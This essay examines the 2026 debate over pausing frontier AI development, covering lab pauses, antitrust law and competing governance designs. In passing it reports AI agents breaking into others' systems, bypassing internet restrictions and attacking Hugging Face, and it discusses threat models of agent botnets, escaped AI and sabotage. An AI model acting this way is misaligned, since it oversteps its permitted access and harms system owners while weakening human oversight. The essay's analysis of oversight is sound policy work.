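Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was no longer willing to be the company that gets a payoff of 0. That makes sense in the game, but it is also a reason to discount any unilateral pledge, because the company that makes it can drop it once keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

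A few months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work. The effect of a pause depends on which activity stops. Stopping training prevents a company from building a more capable model, although staff can still use the current one for research. Stopping release protects the public from misuse but lets the company keep using the model, including to build its successor. Limiting internal use most directly slows recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, and a large training run needs a data centre full of chips, but only insiders can tell how many agents are writing research code. In the game's terms, p is close to 1 for release and may be close to 0 for internal use.

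Most of the 2026 pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (both 2026) describe the summer pauses. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* cover what OpenAI paused in September.

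| Company | What it stopped | Kind of pause | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from July | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Testing and training | The training pause lasted several weeks; the rest is unclear |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Training | Yes, after two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | Yes, on 28 August |
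| OpenAI, August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Internal use | Probably; release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Training and internal use | At least partly, it seems |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | OpenAI shelved that version |

OpenAI said it would resume the work it stopped in September only when it was confident in additional safeguards. People outside the company were using GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so OpenAI has probably resumed at least some of that work. It is unclear whether the company has resumed all of it, or what convinced the company that this was safe.

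These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the game, in which a company that stops alone gets nothing. Both labs had their own reasons to stop, because their agents had broken into other people's systems, and a lab that doesn't know why may not want to train its next model the same way. A two-week pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than a two-year one. But the pauses aren't evidence that a lab would stop alone for long, or would stop at all without an embarrassing incident.

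### The employee letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signers at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement.

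Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, rather than for a slowdown itself. This helps to explain how so many people from rival companies could sign the letter, since they could agree on that request even if some thought a slowdown would not be needed for ten years and others thought it was needed already.

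In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the time to slow down has come, and gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in that attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

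He says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Ten days after the essay was published, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

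Of Amodei's three steps, the second requires rivals to agree. Companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes one possible agreement, under which a developer whose model could break into software at a certain success rate would have to meet agreed alignment standards before going further. Companies could also restrict the computing power in a training run, the structure of the run, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei did not want to wait for legislation. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

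Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly supported the essay on the day it came out. According to Exame (2026), Altman had already told his staff that week that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly together with rivals. Musk's support was narrower. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would pause releases but not the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei most.

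### Objections from Trump and Zuckerberg

Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Exame reports that he dismissed the existential risk and prioritized the American lead over China. A few days earlier, Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, had attacked this reasoning, asking whether he should envy another country for being quicker to build machines that it couldn't control either.

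Ball's answer works only if the machines are uncontrollable. If they are controllable but dangerous in the wrong hands, it matters who has them first, and Amodei agrees with Trump about that. Amodei wants to keep the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by preventing the theft of models. A September report from Mozilla, cited in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put the gap between leading closed American models and open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, at just over four months. A one-year American slowdown would last nearly three times as long as that gap, and would eliminate the lead unless chip controls or an agreement slowed China as well.

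Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model. His example shows that a company can delay a release on its own when it finds a problem. But Amodei is worried about problems that nobody has found yet, and about work done before launch. Meta also had less to lose by delaying than OpenAI or Anthropic, which were ahead of it.

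### When a joint slowdown breaks the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. These "per se" offences include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output, and a joint pause is, on its face, an agreement of the last kind.

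The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they meet defined safety thresholds. If each lab decides independently whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the labs carries the most risk. If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and calls the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

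The measures that make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute under antitrust law. Verification makes cheating easier to detect and penalties discourage it, but written rules for verification and penalties are also good evidence that the companies made an agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored AI pause, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A company would still risk years of litigation and treble damages, which are three times the harm a plaintiff proves.

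The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces these risks for competitors that do research together. Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial for pacing agreements. The act suits labs that want to study alignment jointly, but a pause is partly a promise not to do research. A court would treat labs much more favorably if they invested jointly in safety and each set their own timetable.

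The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, possibly harming paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs rely mainly on the public replies to Amodei on 12 September, but also cite the July letter as an earlier sign of coordination, Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports. They will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement, such as a promise to a rival to delay a model, and not just calls for the industry to slow down. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow should help the defence.

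### What a letter from the government could allow

A company can ask the government in advance whether it would object to a plan. The Justice Department replies with a business-review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge the conduct the company described, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Ball has expressed interest in an FTC "no-action letter", in which the agency would announce that it won't treat narrowly defined coordination on a slowdown as cartel behaviour.

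Such a letter could cover a fixed period in which labs stop training or internal use above a stated capability threshold, with an outside evaluator deciding when a model has crossed it. It could withhold protection from any agreement or discussion about:

- prices, discounts and subscription terms;
- which customers each company will serve;
- how to divide countries, industries or products between the companies;
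- models below the threshold.

The labs would send their test results to the evaluator and not to each other, because a company that knows a rival's launch date can plan its prices around it. These exclusions address the ordinary kinds of collusion, but the delay itself still limits what the companies sell, so the letter would have to approve the delay explicitly.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this guidance as a useful template for sharing information about weaknesses in AI models, but not for agreements on release dates or the pace of development. A lab can therefore be fairly confident that it may legally warn rivals about a jailbreak, but it can't assume that the companies may agree to delay launches until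 the flaw is fixed.

A letter also protects a company only from the agency that wrote it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the agency's opinion persuasive. A letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit. Only Congress can create an exemption that binds everyone. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

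Officials have encouraged companies to ask but have not offered an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", and his department was reportedly considering new guidance in September. The companies disagree about what they need. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing information and Amodei meant agreeing on speed. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked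 Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

### Safety as a cover for a cartel

Competitors have colluded to limit technical progress before. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement was about the quality of engineering, not prices, so an agreement between AI companies to slow down could also be illegal even if it leaves prices alone.

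Ferguson, the FTC chairman, distrusts safety rules that would keep out competitors, and said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for such rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Competing with those companies may bias Gomez, but it also means he would notice if the rules hurt smaller firms.

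Ball says each new model has a short, profitable period before competitors catch up, and a slowdown would benefit the leading labs by lengthening it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he believes many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but that the labs are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A pause that bound only the leading labs would work poorly as a cartel, because those rivals would use the time to catch up. The pause would be much more valuable to the leading labs if the law also held back smaller companies, so Ferguson's worry about combining the two is reasonable.

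The terms of a pause are better evidence of whether it is really about safety than the motives of the people who propose it. A genuine safety pause would specify the danger, end when an outside evaluator found that the companies had dealt with it, and leave developers far below the threshold free to continue. Companies that limited internal use of their models would give up something valuable. Unless the danger was misuse by the public, a pause that stopped only releases would deserve more suspicion, because customers would get less while the companies kept improving their models in private.

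Ball himself warns that anti-competitive moves presented as safety measures weaken the case for coordination. His example is a set of safeguards in Anthropic's Fable that made the model's output worse. He was about to join Anthropic's main rival when he made this criticism, which is another reason to have someone outside the industry decide what counts as a safeguard.

### What governments add

A government can convene the companies, set the agenda and keep commercial subjects out of the discussion. Its presence would make secret collusion harder but would not make an agreement legal. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave the companies no immunity from antitrust law without authority from Congress.

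Governments can also check compliance better than rivals can. They can demand records of computing power and electricity use, and their intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects abroad. Evaluators embedded in the companies could monitor how the companies use their own AI internally, if they are allowed to tell the government what they see.

The companies most need someone to punish cheating. A court will not enforce an illegal contract, so a lab that broke a private pause might owe its rivals nothing. A government could set the penalty, F, by law, but it would have to be very high. If one point in the game were worth $1 billion and the chance of detection were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. The highest fine in the New York and Illinois laws is $3 million. Losing a licence or access to chips would deter a lab far more.

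A law that ordered every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, Felstead called this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. By November, Amodei was proposing it in outline. His principles for legislation include pacing the frontier in general and setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic processes, not any single lab, should decide the pace of AI.

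### The channel between the US and China

American law cannot stop a lab in China. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

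It is unclear whether that exchange took place or whether either country has used the channel to report anything. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for establishing the hotline and encouraging cooperation, but he cited no results. The hotline could still be useful, because if Chinese officials saw an attack by American agents, they could ask before retaliating whether anyone had ordered it. But neither country has promised through the channel to slow down, let inspectors in or accept a penalty.

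China may also be reluctant to accept Amodei's plan because it asks China to coordinate on safety while the US continues to deny it advanced chips. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development". But Amodei relies on the chip controls to make a slowdown safe for the US. If the US relaxed them to win China's agreement, it would lose much of its protection against China cheating.

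## Who should make the decisions

Amodei's plan divides the decision among companies, Congress and the Chinese government, and any of them could refuse. Other writers would leave the final decision to one group or institution. Their main candidates are companies under ordinary law, licensed companies, a national government, an international body, and a coalition of states that bans superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

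Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Whoever controls AGI could use it to build superintelligence, so most proposals are meant to settle who will control AGI before it arrives.

### Companies under ordinary law

AI labs could be subject only to the same laws on fraud, negligence and contracts as other businesses, with each company's board deciding what to train and when to stop. The argument for this is that governments regulate new technology badly. Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the idea in *Radical Optionality*, but they give two of the better examples of bad regulation. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because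 people kept breathing the pollution from other fuels. They reject leaving AI to the market because advanced AI will have military uses, and hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market.

A rapid rise in AI capability may also favour the companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares such a rise to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement because nobody can write rules fast enough. Much would then depend on the values and competence of the few people in charge.

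Bostrom wants those people to answer to more owners. In his model, people all over the world could buy shares in an AGI company, and so could foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, but it could still block a product or halt development, which brings his model close to licensing.

He argues that this would be fairer than national ownership, which would leave 95.8% of humanity with no stake if the US owned the project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both figures show extreme inequality, and the comparison treats a vote and a share as the same kind of influence,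 although a poor American has a vote but probably owns few shares or none.

Under ordinary law, the people in charge of an AI company could see the danger and still be unable to stop development. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its investor Microsoft might well replace him. If he succeeded, another lab would carry on. Even a careful lab that built superintelligence first would have to prevent careless labs from building it too, and only governments can lawfully do that.

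### Companies under licence

Under a licensing system, AI labs stay private, but the government sets a threshold that a company may not cross until it satisfies a regulator or an approved private verifier.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed that an international authority should eventually inspect, audit and safety-test any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and limit its deployment. Companies and open-source developers below that level would not need licences or audits. It also suggested that companies could first adopt some of the requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries could then impose them.

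Dean Ball's proposal relies on private verifiers, as does an earlier proposal for "regulatory markets" by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Winter and Bullock support the idea but point out that both proposals need a highly competent government office to license the verifiers and dismiss bad ones. With private verification, the government can hire fewer experts, but it still needs some very good ones.

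Thresholds also go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but a law with a training-cost threshold might not have covered the model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, because amending a statute can take many months.

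The worst failure of a licensing system would be to approve a model that then caused a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to align very advanced AI with human values. If that is right, a regulator could confirm that a lab had run every required test and still not know whether the model was safe. Granting the licence might even make things worse by leading everyone else to stop worrying.

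### A government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he writes. He expects superintelligence to be decisive in war, and would rather put it under a president's chain of command than under an unelected chief executive.

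A government might also guard the technology better. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. A congressional commission on China has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Winter and Bullock, who oppose such a project, agree that no technology company has nearly as much experience of keeping secrets as the government. But the government could not normally give the labs' many foreign researchers security clearance to work on a secret project.

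In a secret government project to build superintelligence, the president and a few officials would make the decisions, and very few other people would know about them. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after he became president on Franklin Roosevelt's death. A modern project with the same secrecy could produce a superintelligence that obeyed a president whom neither Congress nor the public could check.

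A national project could also start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country that builds superintelligence will either lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dictate to all the others. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking the training run or, in the extreme case, attacking the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

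The threat deters a country only if its rivals can tell what it is building. If they can't, they could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities, and telling rivals in advance what would provoke a response.

Aschenbrenner's date has not passed, but the US is not obviously on course to meet it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls instead of tightening them. The Super Intelligence Force, which has no budget, does little to change this.

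### An international inspector or laboratory

An international body could inspect national projects or run its own. OpenAI's 2023 essay allowed for both. It compared the inspector to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and suggested that governments might also set up a joint project that many existing labs could join.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, consider AI disarmament "a nonstarter". A country that gives up missiles saves money for schools and hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. Models are easy to share, though, because one country can copy a model without depriving the other. The U.S. and Chinese governments could promise to exchange their best models, but each would suspect the other of withholding a better one.

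They propose to solve this by merging leading American and Chinese labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best lab in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investments to it. The lab would train one base model, adapt it separately for each country, and give each country roughly half of the computing power for running it. Neither side could then use AI to dominate the other, and neither would have to hurry.

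The last claim is doubtful. Goldstein and Salib admit that the lab reassures both countries only as long as it stays at the frontier. If a private company in Texas or a military programme in China started to catch up, the joint lab would have to speed up, however dangerous that was. In the worst case, one government would use what its researchers had learned there to build a better model in secret. Even if the arrangement worked perfectly, it would leave the other 190 or so governments without control over the world's most powerful technology.

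Bostrom is sceptical of broader international projects because treaties take years and a lab with staff from nearly 200 countries would find it hard to keep secrets. No international organisation runs a frontier AI project today. An international body that inspects AI projects is easier to start with than one that builds AI, because it needs fewer secrets and less agreement about what to build.

### Prohibition until agreed conditions are met

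In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Supporters of a ban argue that if superintelligence might kill everyone, nobody should build it while its makers can't explain how they would control it. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, given how strictly governments treat much smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power.

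Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, shows what a ban might involve:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
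- Governments restrict research that would bring superintelligence closer or help people evade the treaty.

The treaty's upper limit on training is a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid even repeating that training run, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. An Executive Council, initially made up of the US and China, would govern the treaty and could change the thresholds.

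MIRI concedes that a ban would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though it thinks the present course creates more of that risk. It also says that the political will for a ban does not exist. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders objected that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. MIRI's proposed treaty relies mostly on monitoring chips, not people, but restricting research would also require governments to pay attention to what researchers are doing.

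The worst failure would be a government successfully hiding a project from the inspectors. That government would have no competition, and the countries that kept their promise would have no comparable AI of their own. A ban might also last longer than necessary. The 2025 statement doesn't say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and the two governments on the Executive Council might not want to give up control of everyone's chips.

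### Preparing to act and losing the ability to act

Winter and Bullock don't think governments need to choose among these designs yet. Their approach, which they call "radical optionality," is to build up the government's ability to regulate while avoiding heavy restrictions for now. Their two main reasons are that nobody can predict what transformative AI will be able to do, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information.

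They would spend almost without limit on this preparation, even on a measure that had a 95% chance of wasting the money, because a small improvement in how the transition goes would be worth far more. They want reporting duties, government testing, audits, better security at the labs, and protection for employees who report a serious danger even when no law has been broken. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They would also leave state AI laws in place until Congress agrees on a replacement.

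Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which might be useful in a crisis but which a government can also use to punish its critics. They cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, looks at how a government could lose the ability to restrain AI while it is still making up its mind. Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its treaty, identifies 15 ways this could happen and considers five almost impossible to reverse:

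- algorithms continue to improve;
- researchers find new and much cheaper ways to build capable AI;
- someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model;
- someone publishes or steals such a model;
- an AI that can survive without human help gets loose.

The MIRI treaty restricts research because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24, below the treaty's limit, in a little over four years. At the faster rate, that would take less than 14 months.

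A dangerous model is even harder to contain after training. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can run it on a few. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and one government cannot reliably prove to another that a company has deleted them all. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can automate enough AI research to build a dangerous successor, even if the first model is harmless in itself. He expects no clear warning before governments lose their chance to act, so he wants them to act early.

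Winter and Bullock agree with Barnett on much of what governments should do now. They all want companies to report what their models can do, whistleblowers to be protected, outsiders to audit the labs, and governments to exchange information. On exchanging information, Winter and Bullock think first of allies, while Barnett thinks first of China. Barnett says his recommendations don't amount to a halt. Some would still burden businesses. He wants new AI chips to have location trackers that nobody can switch off, and he wants fewer chips sold directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

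The two essays disagree about which mistakes a government could correct later. Winter and Bullock worry that bad regulation would be hard to remove, and they oppose a treaty that would ban frontier development. Barnett worries that a company will train a model that makes regulation impossible. His point about deletion is a problem for radical optionality, because a government that spends three years building up its capacity but lets a lab automate its research in the second year may lose the option it valued most. Winter and Bullock could accept an early limit on automated research and keep their light approach to almost everything else, if regulators could define that capability well enough.

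### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

All five designs assume that if the people in charge behave badly, someone else can resist them. Ball questions that assumption in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), an essay he wrote at OpenAI in a personal capacity and also published under the title "These Parchment Barriers". The phrase comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits alone would restrain people in power. Ball's argument runs as follows:

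1. Political power depends on force, and rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use it.
2. They have also needed officials to run the state and taxpayers to pay for it.
3. Rulers therefore had to keep a large number of people willing to cooperate, which gave those people something to bargain with.
4. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, AI could do the officials' work, and data centres could produce the revenue that used to come from human labour.
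5. A ruler who had all of these would no longer need to bargain with the public, even if elections continued.

The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 shows what the first three steps mean in practice. It collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the parliament building, whereas an obedient robot army would have done so.

Steps 4 and 5 are less certain. An automated army would still need factories, spare parts and engineers, and a government that got its revenue from data centres would depend on whoever ran them. But those groups are much smaller than an army or the taxpaying population, and a ruler could more easily pay or threaten them. Oil states show that rulers who don't rely on taxing their people can often ignore them.

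The argument also applies to companies. A lab depends on its engineers, who can resign, leak or refuse to do the work. Once its models can do the engineering, the lab needs far fewer engineers. If a government then ran its army and offices on that lab's models, officials would find it hard to refuse the company anything. Nationalising the lab would not solve the problem, because the state would then own the military force, the administration and the source of revenue, and would no longer need the company's cooperation.

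Ball wants a balance in which no actor, or small group of actors, can dominate the rest. He doesn't conclude that everyone should have unlimited access to powerful AI, since a world in which any malicious person could harm millions would also be badly balanced. His standard rules out a corporate monopoly and Aschenbrenner's national project, and it counts heavily against a joint laboratory that two governments control. The argument applies less to a two-member council that enforces a ban, because the council would control chips but would not have a superintelligence to use against anyone.

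Winter and Bullock suggest forbidding officials to use any AI system that fails a test of whether it refuses illegal orders. This would partly substitute for soldiers who refuse such orders. Someone the government couldn't dismiss would have to control the test, or the ban would become another protection that exists only on paper.

### A model that can do most of a lab's research

Suppose a company's engineers discover that an unreleased model can do most of their research. No one outside the company knows, and the engineers haven't decided whether to let the model work on its successor.

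| Design | Who learns of it | Who can stop it | Who can be removed for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under ordinary law | Executives and some staff | The chief executive or the board | The chief executive, by the board; directors, by shareholders |
| Companies under licence | Also the verifier and the agency, if the licence covers internal use | The agency | Executives, the agency's head and the verifier |
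| Government project | Project staff and officials with clearance | The president and the project's head | The head, by the president; the president, by voters or Congress |
| International inspector | Inspectors, then member governments | The authority, if its members support it | Officials, by the governments that appointed them |
| Joint US–China laboratory | Its staff and both governments | Both governments together | The lab's managers, by both governments |
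| Prohibition | Inspectors, or officials who hear from a whistleblower | The government where the lab is, with pressure from the others | Executives, and officials who failed to enforce the ban |

Under ordinary law, the formal power to remove people may have little effect. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff had this influence because the company could not do its research without them. A company with superintelligence could do its research without its staff, so its board or chief executive could ignore a similar threat, even from employees who wanted the work to stop.

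Licensing does better if the licence covers internal use and comes with embedded evaluators or a duty to report the discovery within days. A licence that only covers release would not require the company to tell anyone when it makes the discovery. The agency could still decide badly, but the people making the decision would not also own the model.

In a government project, the officials who learn of the discovery would be the ones who had promised to beat China. They could stop, but they would be under pressure not to. Voters could remove the president at the next election if they found out what had happened.

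If an international inspector tells all the members about an American lab's progress, China learns that the US may soon pull far ahead. In the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, that could provoke the sabotage the inspections were meant to prevent. The joint laboratory avoids the surprise because the US and Chinese governments find out together. However, both can copy the model, so neither can stop the work unless the other agrees.

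A ban is weakest once a lab has made the discovery it was meant to prevent. A lab that trained the model above the limit has broken the law, but one that used better algorithms to stay below it may not have. Barnett would have officials monitor how the developer runs its models and watch for theft, even if the company promised to delete the new model. Anyone who favours a ban therefore has a strong reason to want it in place before a lab makes the discovery.

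In early December 2026, the company could have kept the decision to itself for some time. State law required it to report on internal use, but a summary might not have come for three months, and there was no licence that an agency could suspend.

### What the two sides would have to find out

People who disagree about these designs often disagree about speed. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. They think AI could then become far more capable than people within months or a few years. If this takes years, a regulator can learn from its mistakes, and Winter and Bullock's preparations may be enough, but if it takes months, there will be no time to write new rules or set up a laboratory with China. Agreeing about speed wouldn't settle who should be in charge, though, since Bostrom uses speed to argue for human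 discretion and Barnett uses it to argue for early limits.

Officials may not become competent in time. Winter and Bullock report that private pay for AI experts can be many times what governments offer, and that even UK AISI, with about ten times CAISI's funding, gets far less than the stakes justify. They suggest a reserve of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. This would help with testing, security and monitoring, but not with alignment if MIRI is right that nobody knows how to do it.

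Rivals can verify an agreement to prevent a big training run more easily than an agreement to delete the resulting model. A small number of factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and most of those chips are in large data centres, so an inspector has a good chance of finding a big training run. But no inspector can confirm that a company has deleted its last copy of a model. Rival governments are also unlikely to welcome inspectors into their military data centres today, although the US and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

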